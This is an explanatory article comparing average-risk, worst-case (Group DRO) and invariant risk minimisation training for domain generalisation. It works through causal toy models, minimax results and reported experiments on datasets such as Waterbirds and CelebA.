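# Invariant risk minimisation and average-risk training: average against worst-case performance across domains

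## What do average-risk, worst-case and invariant training each minimise?

In machine learning, *domain generalisation* is the task of training a model on data from several sources, such as hospitals, cameras or countries, so that it predicts well on data from a new source. Three common training rules differ in what they minimise. Average-risk training minimises the average error over the sources. Worst-case training minimises the error in the model's worst source. Invariant training minimises error only among models that rely on relationships that hold in the same way in every source. The rules often choose different models, because a relationship that helps in most sources can weaken or reverse in another.

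*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) gives the usual illustration, a thought experiment in which most photographs of cows show green pasture and most photographs of camels show desert sand. A neural network can reach a low training error by labelling green landscapes "cow" and beige landscapes "camel", but it then fails on an easy picture of a cow on a beach. *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) had already reported a similar failure in a commercial image tagger. The tagger's top label for a cow on an alpine pasture was "cow", at 99%. For two pictures of cows at the seaside, the top five labels included "water" and "beach". One of these pictures also got "mammal", but neither got "cow".

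Beery and colleagues then used camera traps, fixed cameras that fire when an animal moves past, to measure the problem. They trained a classifier on pictures from ten places in the American Southwest, then tested it on pictures taken at those places on other days and at nine new places in the same region with the same species. The error was 19% at the familiar places and 41% at the new ones. Cropping each picture to the animal reduced the errors to 8% and 20%, so the gap shrank in absolute terms but grew as a ratio. The mix of species was similar in both sets, so it probably doesn't explain the gap. The network dates from before 2018 and its error rates are a poor guide to current models, but the test design is still good.

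### The vocabulary

Each camera location in that study is a *domain*, meaning one source or condition of data collection with its own distribution of inputs $X$ and labels $Y$. Many papers say "environment" instead, so the usual index for a domain is $e$. The model-builder has data from a set of training domains, $\mathcal{E}_{tr}$, and hopes the model will do well in a larger set of possible domains, $\mathcal{E}_{all}$, most of which nobody has sampled.

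A *predictor* $f$ turns an input $x$ into a prediction $f(x)$. A loss function $\ell$ scores that prediction against the true label, for instance by the squared difference between them. The *risk* of the predictor in domain $e$ is its expected loss there:

$$R^e(f) = \mathbb{E}\left[\ell(f(X^e), Y^e)\right]$$

In practice, we have only $n_e$ examples from the domain, not the whole distribution, so we average the loss over those examples to get the *empirical risk*.

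We can split a predictor into two stages, $f = w \circ \Phi$. The *representation* $\Phi$ turns the raw input into features, and the *classifier* $w$ turns the features into a prediction. We call $w$ a classifier even when the label is a number. In the cow example, one representation might keep the outline of the animal and drop the background, while another might keep the background and drop the outline.

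A *causal feature* is an input that directly causes the label in the process that generates the data. The person labelling the photographs looks at the animal's shape, so shape is a causal feature for cows. A *spurious feature* is an input whose relation to the label changes from domain to domain, as the relation between grass and cows does. A model may still learn to rely on a spurious feature, because the feature can be highly informative in every training domain.

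We can only see that a relation changes across domains if we know which domain each example came from, and this information is often lost from datasets. Arjovsky and colleagues give the example of MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. The original digits came from different writers under different conditions, and the makers of MNIST shuffled them so that the training and test sets had similar mixes of writers. Shuffling made the two sets more alike, but it also discarded the evidence about what stays stable from one writer to the next.

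### The three objectives

With $m$ training domains, average-risk training solves

$$\min_f \; \frac{1}{m}\sum_{e \in \mathcal{E}_{tr}} R^e(f)$$

Worst-case training over the same domains solves

$$\min_f \; \max_{e \in \mathcal{E}_{tr}} R^e(f)$$

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) solves

$$\min_{\Phi,\, w} \; \frac{1}{m}\sum_{e \in \mathcal{E}_{tr}} R^e(w \circ \Phi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w \in \arg\min_{\bar w} R^e(\bar w \circ \Phi) \;\text{ for every } e \in \mathcal{E}_{tr}$$

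The average and worst-case formulas differ only in how they combine the domain risks into one number. IRM keeps the average and adds a constraint. (Arjovsky and colleagues write a sum where the formula here has a mean; dividing by $m$ does not change the solution.) In the constraint, $\bar w$ runs over all classifiers that can be put on top of $\Phi$, and "arg min" is the set of those with the lowest risk in domain $e$. For a fixed representation $\Phi$, the constraint therefore requires a single $w$ that is among the best classifiers in every domain. If such a $w$ exists, $w \circ \Phi$ is an *invariant predictor*.

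In Arjovsky and colleagues' example, the photographs come from two domains, say two countries, with 80% of cows on grass in one and 90% in the other. Suppose that cows and camels are equally common, that camels stand on sand as often as cows stand on grass, and that the remaining cows are on sand and the remaining camels on grass. A representation that keeps only the background colour then violates the constraint. Given a green picture, the best probability to assign to "cow" is 0.8 in one country and 0.9 in the other, so no single classifier is best in both. If the loss counts only right and wrong labels, however, the rule "green means cow" is best in both countries and satisfies the constraint. For squared error and cross-entropy (the usual loss for predicted probabilities), the constraint requires the expected label, given the features, to be the same in every domain where those feature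 values occur.

A representation that discards the whole input can be invariant if the average label is the same in every domain, but it predicts almost nothing. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) therefore minimises the average risk among the predictors that satisfy the invariance constraint. This constraint puts one optimisation problem inside another, so the version people use in practice, IRMv1, replaces it with a penalty on a gradient.

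The standard method, *empirical risk minimisation* (ERM), minimises the mean loss over all the training examples pooled together. A domain with $n_e$ of the $n$ examples then gets a weight of $n_e/n$, whereas the mean over $m$ domains gives each a weight of $1/m$. The literature uses the name ERM for both. *From Single-Hospital to Multi-Centre Applications* (2023), a study of intensive-care data from several hospitals, defines ERM as the mean over domains and notes that this equals pooled training only if the domains have equal sample sizes or the examples are reweighted to compensate.

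This can change which predictor wins. Take a hospital with 9,000 patients, another with 1,000, and three invented predictors:

| Predictor | Risk, large hospital | Risk, small hospital | Pooled risk | Mean over hospitals | Worst risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.14 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| B | 0.16 | 0.32 | 0.18 | 0.24 | 0.32 |
| C | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Pooling selects A, the mean over hospitals selects B, and worst-case training selects C. The table does not show which of them, if any, is invariant. C has equal risks in the two hospitals, but this does not make it invariant, because the constraint requires the same classifier to be best in every domain, whatever its risk there.

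Neither set of weights is correct in general. Equal weights suit someone who cares about hospitals equally, and pooling suits someone who expects future patients to come from each hospital in the same proportions as past ones. *Sampling and Loss Weights in Multi-Domain Training* (2025) argues on statistical grounds for departing from both, by giving more weight to domains whose empirical risk more reliably estimates their true risk.

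### Three targets that are easy to confuse

We can compute the objectives above, at least approximately, from training data. But people want a predictor to perform well later, and "later" can mean more than one thing.

One possible target is the average risk over future domains, $\mathbb{E}_{e \sim Q}\, R^e(f)$, where $Q$ is a probability distribution over the domains that might turn up. If the training domains are independent draws from the same $Q$, their mean risk is a sensible estimate of this target. The estimate's accuracy depends on the number of domains as well as the number of examples. In *Generalizing from Several Related Classification Tasks to a New Unlabeled Sample* (2011), Blanchard, Lee and Scott proved an error bound for their method. Part of that bound shrinks only as one over the square root of the number of domains, however many examples each domain holds.

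A predictor can also have a low average risk and still do very badly in some domains. If its risk is 0.05 in 99 domains and 0.90 in the hundredth, its average risk is about 0.06. *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?* (2025) points out that the average error across domains is the error on one large domain that mixes them all, and that keeping it low can be very different from keeping the error low in every domain at once.

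Worst-case training minimises the largest risk over the training domains, $\max_{e \in \mathcal{E}_{tr}} R^e(f)$. If this is low, the risk is low in every training domain. It is also low on any mixture of them, because the risk on a mixture is a weighted average of the separate risks and cannot exceed the largest. This guarantee does not extend to new kinds of domain.

The worst risk over all possible domains, $\max_{e \in \mathcal{E}_{all}} R^e(f)$, is the most ambitious target, and the one that Arjovsky and colleagues set for IRM. People call both this and the training-domain maximum "worst-case performance", but the training domains are a subset of the possible ones, so the maximum over them is only a lower bound on the maximum over all. The IRM objective contains no maximum, so any link between it and this target has to come from assumptions about how domains differ.

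Some such assumption is unavoidable. *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization* (Eastwood, Robey and colleagues, 2022) states that minimising the worst risk over all domains is impossible without restrictions on how the domains may vary. Suppose no training picture shows a beach. Then the data are equally compatible with a future domain in which large horned animals on beaches are labelled "cow" and one in which they are labelled "camel". A predictor that is right in one of these domains is wrong in the other, and more photographs of pastures would not show which to expect. If $\mathcal{E}_{all}$ contains both, no predictor does well in the worst case. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) makes the more general point that every method for this problem must assume that something stays the same between the training domains and the test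 domain, and that the methods differ in what they assume.

Eastwood and colleagues think that minimising average risk is too fragile and minimising worst-case risk is too conservative. They propose minimising something in between, the *quantile risk*, which is the level that a predictor's risk stays below in a chosen fraction of domains.

### Domains as interventions on one system

The most common way to restrict how domains may differ comes from the theory of causation. A *structural equation model* writes each variable as a function of its direct causes and some independent noise. Here is a small one from Arjovsky and colleagues, in which $X_1$ causes $Y$ and $Y$ causes $X_2$:

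$$X_1 \leftarrow \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2), \qquad Y \leftarrow X_1 + \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2), \qquad X_2 \leftarrow Y + \mathcal{N}(0, 1)$$

The arrow means "compute the right-hand side and assign it to the left", and $\mathcal{N}(0, v)$ is a fresh random draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance $v$. The task is to predict $Y$ from $X_1$ and $X_2$. $X_1$ could be exposure to a toxin, $Y$ the severity of the resulting illness and $X_2$ a laboratory reading that the illness raises. An *intervention* replaces one or more of the equations, and every intervention produces a new domain. For example, using a different laboratory changes the equation for $X_2$. Setting $\sigma^2$ to 10 and then to 20 gives two training domains.

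In this system, $X_1$ is the causal feature and $X_2$ is spurious. The prediction $\hat Y = X_1$ is the best possible from $X_1$ alone in both training domains, so it is invariant, even though its expected squared error is 10 in one and 20 in the other. The best weight on $X_2$ depends on $\sigma^2$.

Arjovsky and colleagues count a domain as possible if it results from an intervention that creates no causal loops, keeps the expected value of $Y$ given its direct causes unchanged, and keeps the variance of $Y$ given those causes within a finite range. These rules allow changes to the equation for $X_2$, including fixing $X_2$ at one million. A predictor with a weight of 0.5 on $X_2$ is then wrong by about half a million, and larger interventions increase the error without limit. The predictor $\hat Y = X_1$ is wrong only by the noise in $Y$, whose variance is bounded. The worst risk over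 all possible domains therefore has a finite minimum, and the predictor that uses only the causal feature achieves it.

This depends heavily on which interventions are allowed. If a hidden variable affects both the input and the label, the training data may not be enough to find a predictor that is close to the best in the worst case, even when no intervention changes the equation for $Y$. *A causal framework for distribution generalization* (2020) proves this with a family of models that all generate the same training distribution. After an intervention of strength $i$ on how the hidden variable enters the input, the label equals $\beta + 1/(\tilde\sigma i)$ times the input. The value of $\tilde\sigma$ differs between models and cannot be determined from the training data, so no single predictor is close to the best worst-case choice for the whole family. *Causality and Generalizability*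 (2021) points out that predictors using non-causal features can also do well in the worst case if the possible interventions are mild enough, and that the best predictor generally changes with the class of interventions. It also finds that predicting non-linear relationships outside the range of the training inputs requires strong assumptions, whatever the causal structure.

### Where the objectives come from

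The average-case problem goes back to a 2011 paper by Blanchard, Lee and Scott. Blanchard, Deshmukh and colleagues say in *Domain Generalization by Marginal Transfer Learning* (2021) that, to their knowledge, it was the first study of domain generalisation. The 2011 paper applied its method to sorting blood cells, treating each patient as a domain and using a new patient's unlabelled cells to adjust the predictor. After training on 10 patients and testing on 25 others, the method misclassified 2.29% of cells, against 2.32% for simple pooling, an early sign that pooling can be hard to beat.

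Worst-case training comes from distributionally robust optimisation (DRO), which minimises the highest risk over a chosen set of distributions. Cheng et al. (2026), in *Invariant Gradient Alignment for Robust Reasoning Distillation*, call such sets "uncertainty sets". Group DRO, a variant, uses the training domains, or other known groups in the data, as the set. In practice it resembles ERM with extra weight on domains with larger error.

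The idea of invariance came from statistics. In *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015) started from the fact that the distribution of a label, given all its direct causes, stays the same when someone intervenes on any variable other than the label. This need not hold if some of the causes are left out. Their method therefore searches subsets of the input variables, keeps every subset that predicts the label in the same way in all domains, and treats the variables common to all those subsets as causes. They mainly aimed to discover causes with statistical guarantees, rather than to improve prediction in new domains.

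Arjovsky and colleagues wanted the same principle for neural networks. Searching subsets takes time exponential in the number of variables, and it makes little sense for images, where no single pixel causes the label "cow". IRM therefore learns a representation instead of selecting variables. Its requirement is also weaker, since the same classifier must be best in every domain but the size of the leftover errors may vary, as in the example with $\sigma^2$ at 10 and 20. In December 2026 Lopez-Paz (2026), one of IRM's inventors, still defended invariance as a principle in *Against All Likelihood* but wrote that the empirical evidence for IRM as a better alternative to ERM had been limited.

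## What does a predictor gain and lose by using only causal features?

A simplified version of the toxin example puts numbers on the choice. Only the precision of the laboratory now differs between domains:

$$X_1 \leftarrow \mathcal{N}(0, 1), \qquad Y \leftarrow X_1 + \mathcal{N}(0, 2), \qquad X_2 \leftarrow Y + \mathcal{N}(0, v)$$

$X_1$ is again the exposure, $Y$ the severity of the illness and $X_2$ the laboratory reading. Less precise laboratories have a larger $v$.

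### The running example

Write $N_Y$ for the noise in $Y$ and $N_2$ for the noise in the reading. A linear predictor $aX_1 + bX_2$ then makes the error

$$Y - aX_1 - bX_2 = (1-a-b)X_1 + (1-b)N_Y - bN_2$$

The three terms are independent, so the expected squared error is the sum of their variances, $(1-a-b)^2 + 2(1-b)^2 + b^2v$. Setting $a = 1-b$ removes the first term, whatever $v$ is. The best weights on $X_1$ and $X_2$ therefore have the form $(1-b,\, b)$, and the risk is

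$$R_v(b) = 2(1-b)^2 + b^2 v$$

The same predictor equals $X_1 + b(X_2 - X_1)$. Exposure gives a first guess, and $b$ sets how far to move that guess towards the reading. A larger $b$ (up to 1) removes more of the error caused by the part of the illness that exposure doesn't explain, but adds more of the laboratory's error.

Suppose the training data come in equal amounts from two domains, one with $v = 1$ and one with $v = 3$. The mean risk is $2(1-b)^2 + 2b^2$, which average-risk training minimises at $b = 0.5$. The resulting predictor has a risk of 0.75 in the first domain and 1.25 in the second, with a mean of 1.00. The causal predictor has $b = 0$, so it predicts $\hat Y = X_1$ and has a risk of 2 in every domain.

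| Laboratory noise $v$ | Average-risk predictor ($b = 0.5$) | Causal predictor ($b = 0$) | Best predictor for that domain alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (training) | 0.75 | 2.00 | 0.67 |
| 3 (training) | 1.25 | 2.00 | 1.20 |
| 6 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 1.50 |
| 20 | 5.50 | 2.00 | 1.82 |

The causal predictor has a mean risk of 2 in the familiar domains, double the average-risk predictor's 1, but its risk stays constant as $v$ changes. The two predictors have equal risk at $v = 6$, twice the noise of the worse training laboratory. As $v$ increases further, the average-risk predictor's risk grows without limit.

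Someone who cares only about average performance may still prefer the causal predictor. The average-risk predictor has a risk of $0.5 + v/4$, so its average risk over future domains depends only on their mean $v$, and a few laboratories with very high $v$ can push that mean above 6. If nine laboratories in ten have $v = 2$ and the tenth has $v = 50$, the mean is 6.8 and the average risk is 2.2.

*Invariant Models for Causal Transfer Learning* (Rojas-Carulla, Schölkopf and colleagues, 2015) proves a result of this kind for a similar system in which the reading is $\gamma Y$ plus noise and each domain has its own random $\gamma$. If $\gamma$ has mean zero, so that the reading rises with the illness in some domains and falls in others, pooled training never does better than the causal predictor on average over new domains. If the mean is not zero, the causal predictor still does better on average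 once $\gamma$ varies enough.

Average-risk training partly accounts for a feature's instability if that instability appears in the training data. In the running example, it gives the reading a weight of $2/(2+\bar v)$, where $\bar v$ is the mean noise over the training domains. Pfister, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Stabilizing Variable Selection and Regression*, analyse a similar example in which each domain shifts the reading by its own constant. Pooled least squares then gives the reading a weight of $1/(2 + \mathrm{Var}(I))$, where $\mathrm{Var}(I)$ is the variance of those constants across domains. More varied training domains therefore move average-risk training towards the causal predictor, though the weight on the reading never reaches zero.

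### The minimax theorem

A predictor is *minimax* for a set of domains if no other predictor has a lower worst-case risk over that set. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues consider a set of features $S$ for which the distribution of $Y$ given $X_S$ is the same in every domain. They prove that, under squared error and a technical condition on densities, the predictor $f_S = \mathbb{E}[Y \mid X_S]$ is minimax over all domains that share this conditional distribution. The direct causes of $Y$ form such a set if the domains differ only through interventions on variables other than $Y$. So the causal predictor has the lowest worst-case risk when the mechanism of $Y$ stays fixed and the inputs may change in any way.

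The proof is short. Take any rival predictor $f$ and any domain $Q$ in the set. Now construct a second domain $P$ that keeps the joint distribution of $X_S$ and $Y$ from $Q$ but draws all the other features independently of both. $P$ belongs to the set, because $Y$ given $X_S$ has not changed. The other features are pure noise in $P$, so $f$ cannot beat $f_S$ there. And $f_S$ has the same risk in $P$ as in $Q$, because it uses only $X_S$. Therefore

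$$R^P(f) \;\ge\; R^P(f_S) \;=\; R^Q(f_S)$$

We can do this for every $Q$, so the worst-case risk of $f$ is at least as high as that of $f_S$.

In the running example, $P$ is a laboratory with a broken machine that prints numbers unrelated to the patients. No predictor can have a risk below 2 there, and the causal predictor has a risk of 2 everywhere, so it is minimax. The average-risk predictor has a risk of 3.5 in $P$ if the printed numbers have mean 0 and variance 5, which is about the spread of the training readings.

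*A causal framework for distribution generalization* proves that the causal function is minimax if the set of domains contains at least one intervention that makes the inputs independent of the unobserved influences on $Y$, even if all the other domains are mild. This condition is weaker than allowing the inputs to change arbitrarily, so the practical question is whether a feature could ever become useless.

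If interventions can fix the inputs at any value, the causal predictor is also the only minimax predictor. *Invariance & Causal Representation Learning* (2023) proves this by taking a predictor that differs from the causal one at some input value $z$. An intervention that fixes the inputs at $z$ raises that predictor's risk above the noise level by the squared difference between the two predictions.

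Rojas-Carulla and colleagues looked for the same pattern in yeast. Their data covered gene activity in 160 ordinary samples and 1,479 samples with one gene deleted in each. They predicted the activity of one gene from that of ten others, then tested on a held-out deletion of one of those ten. Pooled regression did well in the 39 problems where the deleted gene was a cause of the target. In another 269, the deleted gene correlated strongly with the target but did not cause it. In these, pooled regression made severe errors more often than a method that searches for an invariant set of features, and predicting the target's mean did comparatively well. On a dataset about schools, however, the search and pooled regression performed about the same. The researchers suspect that the schools did not differ enough.

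### If shifts have a limit

Suppose no laboratory has noise above some limit $V$. For any $b$ other than 0, the worst domain is the one with $v = V$, so the minimax predictor is the best one for that domain. It has $b = 2/(2+V)$ and a worst-case risk of $2V/(2+V)$, which is always below the causal predictor's risk of 2. The causal predictor is therefore not minimax for any finite $V$, although it gets close as $V$ rises. With $V = 20$, the minimax weight on the reading is 1/11 and the worst-case risk is 1.82.

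The gain depends on setting the limit roughly right. In this example, the predictor for a limit of $V$ stays better than the causal one until the noise reaches $2V + 2$, or 42 when $V = 20$. Above that, it does worse, and its risk grows without bound as the noise increases. *A causal framework for distribution generalization* proves more generally, for interventions on the inputs, that a minimax predictor for an assumed set of shifts has a worst-case risk no higher than the causal function's if the real shifts fall inside the set, but can do arbitrarily worse if they don't. Some methods, such as anchor regression, deliberately set such a limit.

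### If only some inputs can change

A predictor can also use a symptom that doctors record in the same way everywhere, $X_3 \leftarrow Y + \mathcal{N}(0, 2)$. The predictor $0.5X_1 + 0.5X_3$ averages two equally noisy guesses and has a risk of 1 in every domain. It is as stable as the causal predictor and has half the risk. The symptom does not cause the illness, but it is not spurious, because its relation to the illness is the same in every domain.

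*How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example with skin cancer. Two patient populations have different skin tones, which changes how one group of symptoms relates to the disease. If another symptom relates to the disease in the same way in both populations, a predictor that uses the causes and that symptom is invariant, as is one that uses only the causes, but the one that includes the symptom may predict better.

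Pfister and colleagues call the largest useful set of this kind the *stable blanket*. It contains the direct causes of the label, the effects of the label that interventions do not disturb, and any other direct causes of those effects. For example, if age also influences a symptom, knowing the patient's age helps to interpret the symptom. The stable blanket leaves out every effect of the label that an intervention changes directly, and everything downstream of such an effect. *Stable Blanket with Hidden Variables and Cycles* (2026) extends the idea to systems with hidden variables and feedback loops.

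Kühne, Schur and Peters (2026) proved in *Prediction-Intervention Games and Invariant Sets* that, among predictors that avoid the excluded features, the one that uses the stable blanket has the lowest risk in every domain. The causal predictor also avoids those features, so its risk is never lower than that of the stable blanket predictor. They also showed that the stable blanket predictor is minimax among all predictors if the interventions are strong enough to make the excluded features uninformative, as in the broken laboratory example.

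The researchers tested this on a real device, a tunnel in which a computer sets the colour of a light and sensors measure the result at three positions. The task was to predict a yes-or-no label computed from one sensor at the first position, while an opponent chose interventions on two sensors at the third. Under strong interventions, the predictor that used every input had the largest error. A predictor that used only the colour settings, which cause the label, was stable. Adding the undisturbed sensors at the second position reduced the error further. A method that searched for stable features in three training domains picked this larger set without a causal graph. The graph one would naturally draw from the device's documentation leads to using only the colour settings. The researchers suspect that this graph omits something like background light, which would affect all the sensors.

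The strength condition matters because an excluded feature can be useful in every domain. In a counterexample from Kühne and colleagues, $Y$ is a fair coin flip and interventions can change how a switch $X_2$ responds to $Y$. Another feature, $X_1$, always equals $Y$ when the switch is at 0, but differs from $Y$ with probability $p$ (below one half) when the switch is at 1. The stable blanket is empty, so its predictor always predicts 1/2 and has a squared error of 0.25. But the switch position is visible and shows how reliable $X_1$ is. A predictor that uses both features has a squared error of at most $p(1-p)$ in every domain, or 0.09 when $p = 0.1$.

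*Which Invariance Should We Transfer?* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2021) shows that the opposite can also happen with the same arrangement of causes and effects. Liu and colleagues study predictors that treat the changeable feature as if someone had set it from outside. For some probabilities, such a predictor has a higher worst-case risk when it uses $X_1$ than when it leaves $X_1$ out, even though the mechanism of $X_1$ never changes. The causal graph alone therefore cannot always determine which stable information to use. Liu and colleagues propose estimating the worst-case risk of each candidate set directly.

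This is consistent with the claim by Arjovsky and colleagues that a predictor is invariant over all possible domains if and only if it is minimax, and if and only if it uses only the direct causes. Their set of possible domains includes interventions on every input, so a predictor can't safely rely on any effect of the label. The set also includes domains with different amounts of noise in $Y$, which is enough to rule out the symptom $X_3$. If the variance of that noise rises from 2 to 6, the best weight on the symptom rises from 0.5 to 0.75.

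We often don't know which symptoms are stable, but a few labelled examples from the new domain can help. Kostin and colleagues prove that, in linear regression with enough training data and some control over how the inputs shift, the number of examples needed to choose between two candidate predictors is roughly inversely proportional to the difference between their risks in the new domain. With fewer examples, no algorithm can choose reliably. Large shifts tend to create large differences in risk, so causal knowledge is most useful when the new domain is very unlike the old ones.

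### If a hidden variable affects exposure and illness

Suppose that poverty, which the data don't record, raises both exposure and the severity of illness. Let the covariance between $X_1$ and the noise in $Y$ be 0.5, and keep their variances at 1 and 2. One extra unit of exposure still causes one extra unit of severity, but a regression of $Y$ on $X_1$ now gives a slope of 1.5, because high exposure is also a sign of poverty.

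"Causal predictor" can therefore mean two things. The slope of 1 is the effect of exposure, and has a risk of 2. The slope of 1.5 gives the best prediction from exposure, with a risk of 1.75, as long as poverty and exposure stay linked in the same way. An intervention that assigns exposure at random with variance $s$ breaks this link. The slope of 1 then still has a risk of 2, but the slope of 1.5 has a risk of $2 + s/4$. The true causal slope is therefore minimax if at least one possible domain breaks the link, but may not be if none does.

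We cannot tell from the example's training data which slope is causal. Both laboratories show a slope of 1.5 on exposure, so $\hat Y = 1.5X_1$ passes the test for an invariant predictor even though 1.5 is not the causal effect. *Achievable distributional robustness when the robust risk is only partially identified* (2025) proves that, in a linear model where domains add shifts to the inputs, the data determine the causal weights only along the directions in which the training domains shift. We would therefore need a domain in which the distribution of exposure changes for reasons unrelated to poverty, and a third laboratory would not help.

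### If the mechanism of the label changes

So far $Y$ has always responded to its causes in the same way. Now let a new treatment change the effect of the toxin, so that $Y \leftarrow \theta X_1 + \mathcal{N}(0, 2)$, with $\theta = 1$ in training. The risk of a predictor with weights $(1-b,\, b)$ becomes

$$(1-b)^2(\theta - 1)^2 + 2(1-b)^2 + b^2 v$$

If the treatment blocks the toxin completely, $\theta$ is 0 and the causal predictor's risk rises from 2 to 3. With $v = 2$, the average-risk predictor's risk rises only from 1 to 1.25. The laboratory reading depends on the illness itself, so it partly corrects for a treatment that was absent from the training data.

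In the extreme case, the reading is more robust than the causal predictor. If $\theta$ can take any value while the laboratory noise stays below a limit, a linear predictor has a finite worst-case risk only if it gives the reading a weight of exactly 1. The best such predictor is $\hat Y = X_2$, which ignores the cause and has a risk of $v$. Causal features protect against shifts only because, and only when, the mechanism from causes to label is more stable than the mechanism from label to effects.

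The theorem fails if the expected value of $Y$ given its causes changes. It still holds if only the variance of the noise in $Y$ changes and stays within a finite range, as in the earlier example with $\sigma^2$. Data-driven methods can require stricter conditions. *Causality-oriented robustness* (2023) studies a linear method with a setting for the strength of shift it should withstand. As that setting goes to infinity, the solution is guaranteed to equal the causal weights if the training domains perturb the inputs in every direction and do not change the noise in $Y$.

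*Causal Regularization for Robust Prediction* (Berarducci, Lembo and colleagues, 2026) treats stable prediction and causal explanation as separate goals. Its estimator moves between ordinary least squares and a more robust limit, and can give stable predictions over a broad class of shifts under weak assumptions. The estimator's weights have a causal interpretation only under further conditions, including that the expected label given its causes stays the same across domains.

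## What does training for the worst training domain achieve?

Average-risk training and the causal predictor give different weights to the laboratory reading. In the running example, worst-case training gives it a weight between the two, but much closer to the average-risk weight.

The training laboratories have noise $v = 1$ and $v = 3$, and the predictor $X_1 + b(X_2 - X_1)$ has risk $2(1-b)^2 + b^2v$. As when the noise has an upper limit, the worst-case predictor is the one with the lowest risk in the noisiest laboratory, so $b = 2/(2+3) = 0.4$.

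| Laboratory noise $v$ | Average-risk predictor ($b = 0.5$) | Worst-case predictor ($b = 0.4$) | Causal predictor ($b = 0$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (training) | 0.75 | 0.88 | 2.00 |
| 3 (training) | 1.25 | 1.20 | 2.00 |
| Mean of the two | 1.00 | 1.04 | 2.00 |
| 20 | 5.50 | 3.92 | 2.00 |

Compared with average-risk training, worst-case training lowers risk by 0.05 in the worse laboratory and raises it by 0.13 in the better one. It also has lower risk at $v = 20$, though its risk there is still almost double the causal predictor's. The advantage over average-risk training at $v = 20$ depends on the direction of the shift. In a future laboratory with no noise, the worst-case predictor would have a risk of 0.72 and the average-risk predictor 0.50.

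### Group DRO step by step

With two domains and one unknown, we can solve the problem by hand. For neural networks, the usual method is Group DRO, in the form that Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, gave it. It rewrites the maximum over domains as a maximum over weights $q$ that are non-negative and sum to 1:

$$\min_\theta \max_q \sum_e q_e R^e(\theta)$$

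Here $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters. The two forms are equivalent because the weights that make the sum largest put everything on the worst domain. Training starts with equal weights and repeats three steps:

1. Pick a domain at random, draw an example from it and compute the loss $\ell$.
2. Multiply that domain's weight by $\exp(\eta\ell)$, where $\eta$ is a step size, then rescale all the weights so that they sum to 1.
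3. Change the model's parameters to reduce the loss on the example, with a step proportional to the domain's new weight.

Suppose the running example starts at $b = 0.5$ with equal weights and $\eta = 0.1$. The expected losses are 0.75 and 1.25, so after one update for each laboratory, the noisier one has a weight of about 0.51. Training then lowers $b$ slightly. The noisier laboratory still has the larger loss, so its weight keeps growing towards 1 and $b$ approaches 0.4. In other problems, the domain with less weight eventually becomes the worst one and regains weight. Training then settles where several domains have equal risk.

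Sagawa and colleagues found that an earlier version of the algorithm, which put its weight on whichever groups had the worst average loss at each step, was unstable in some settings. Their version shifts the weight gradually, and they proved that for convex losses it approaches the best worst-case risk at a rate of one over the square root of the number of steps. Training with it takes less than 5% longer than ordinary training.

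### Worst-case training as a weighted average

At the end of the running example, Group DRO is ordinary training on one laboratory. Proposition 2 of the IRM paper generalises this. Arjovsky and colleagues consider the objective

$$\min_f \max_{e \in \mathcal{E}_{tr}} \left(R^e(f) - r_e\right)$$

where each $r_e$ is a constant baseline, possibly zero. They prove that, under regularity conditions, there are weights $\lambda_e \ge 0$ such that the solution is a stationary point of $\sum_e \lambda_e R^e(f)$, meaning a point where the gradient of this sum is zero.

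We can see why by writing the problem as minimising a number $M$ subject to $R^e(f) - r_e \le M$ for every domain. Under the standard conditions for a constrained minimum, each constraint has a multiplier $\lambda_e$, the multipliers sum to 1, and the gradients of the risks, weighted by these multipliers, sum to zero. A domain with $R^e(f) - r_e < M$ has a multiplier of zero, as the laboratory with $v = 1$ does.

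If the noisier laboratory gets a weight of $\lambda$ and the other gets $1 - \lambda$, the weighted risk equals the risk in a single laboratory with noise $1 + 2\lambda$. The best $b$ for such a laboratory lies between 0.40 and 0.67. No choice of weights gives $b = 0$, so neither average-risk nor worst-case training on these two laboratories can produce a model that ignores the reading, which is the unstable feature. Arjovsky and colleagues describe robust learning as generalising across interpolations of the training domains, and they propose IRM to extrapolate beyond them.

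Worst-case training is still useful despite the proposition, because nobody knows the right weights in advance. For non-convex losses, there may be no fixed weights for which minimising the weighted average gives the worst-case solution. Sagawa and colleagues construct an example with two data points in which the best worst-case solution has a highest loss of 0.6, while minimising any weighted average gives a highest loss of 1.0. The 0.6 solution is a stationary point of some weighted average but does not minimise it.

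### Why large networks needed strong regularisation

Sagawa and colleagues tested Group DRO on three datasets with a known shortcut. For Waterbirds, they cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto new backgrounds, so that 95% of waterbirds in the training set appear on water and 95% of landbirds on land. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. In CelebA, the task is to recognise blond hair in photographs of celebrities, and blond hair is rare among the men in the data. In MultiNLI, the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and words such as "never" are much more common in contradictions. The researchers divided each dataset into groups by label and shortcut, for example waterbirds on land.

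With default settings, Group DRO did no better than average-risk training in the worst group on CelebA. Both had a test accuracy of 41.1% in that group, although both classified almost every training image correctly. A network that fits every training example has a loss near zero in every group, so it nearly minimises both the average and the maximum loss. The remaining errors come from poor generalisation in the small groups, which training losses don't measure.

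The researchers then raised the penalty on large network weights to 1,000 times its default, which stopped the network from memorising the training set. Average-risk training now scored 37.8% on the rare group, while Group DRO scored 86.7%. Group DRO's average accuracy was lower, at 93.5% against 95.8%. On Waterbirds, Group DRO already helped at the default penalty, scoring 76.9% in the worst group against 60.0% for average-risk training, and a stronger penalty raised its score to 84.6%. The stronger penalty did not help on MultiNLI, but stopping the training early did.

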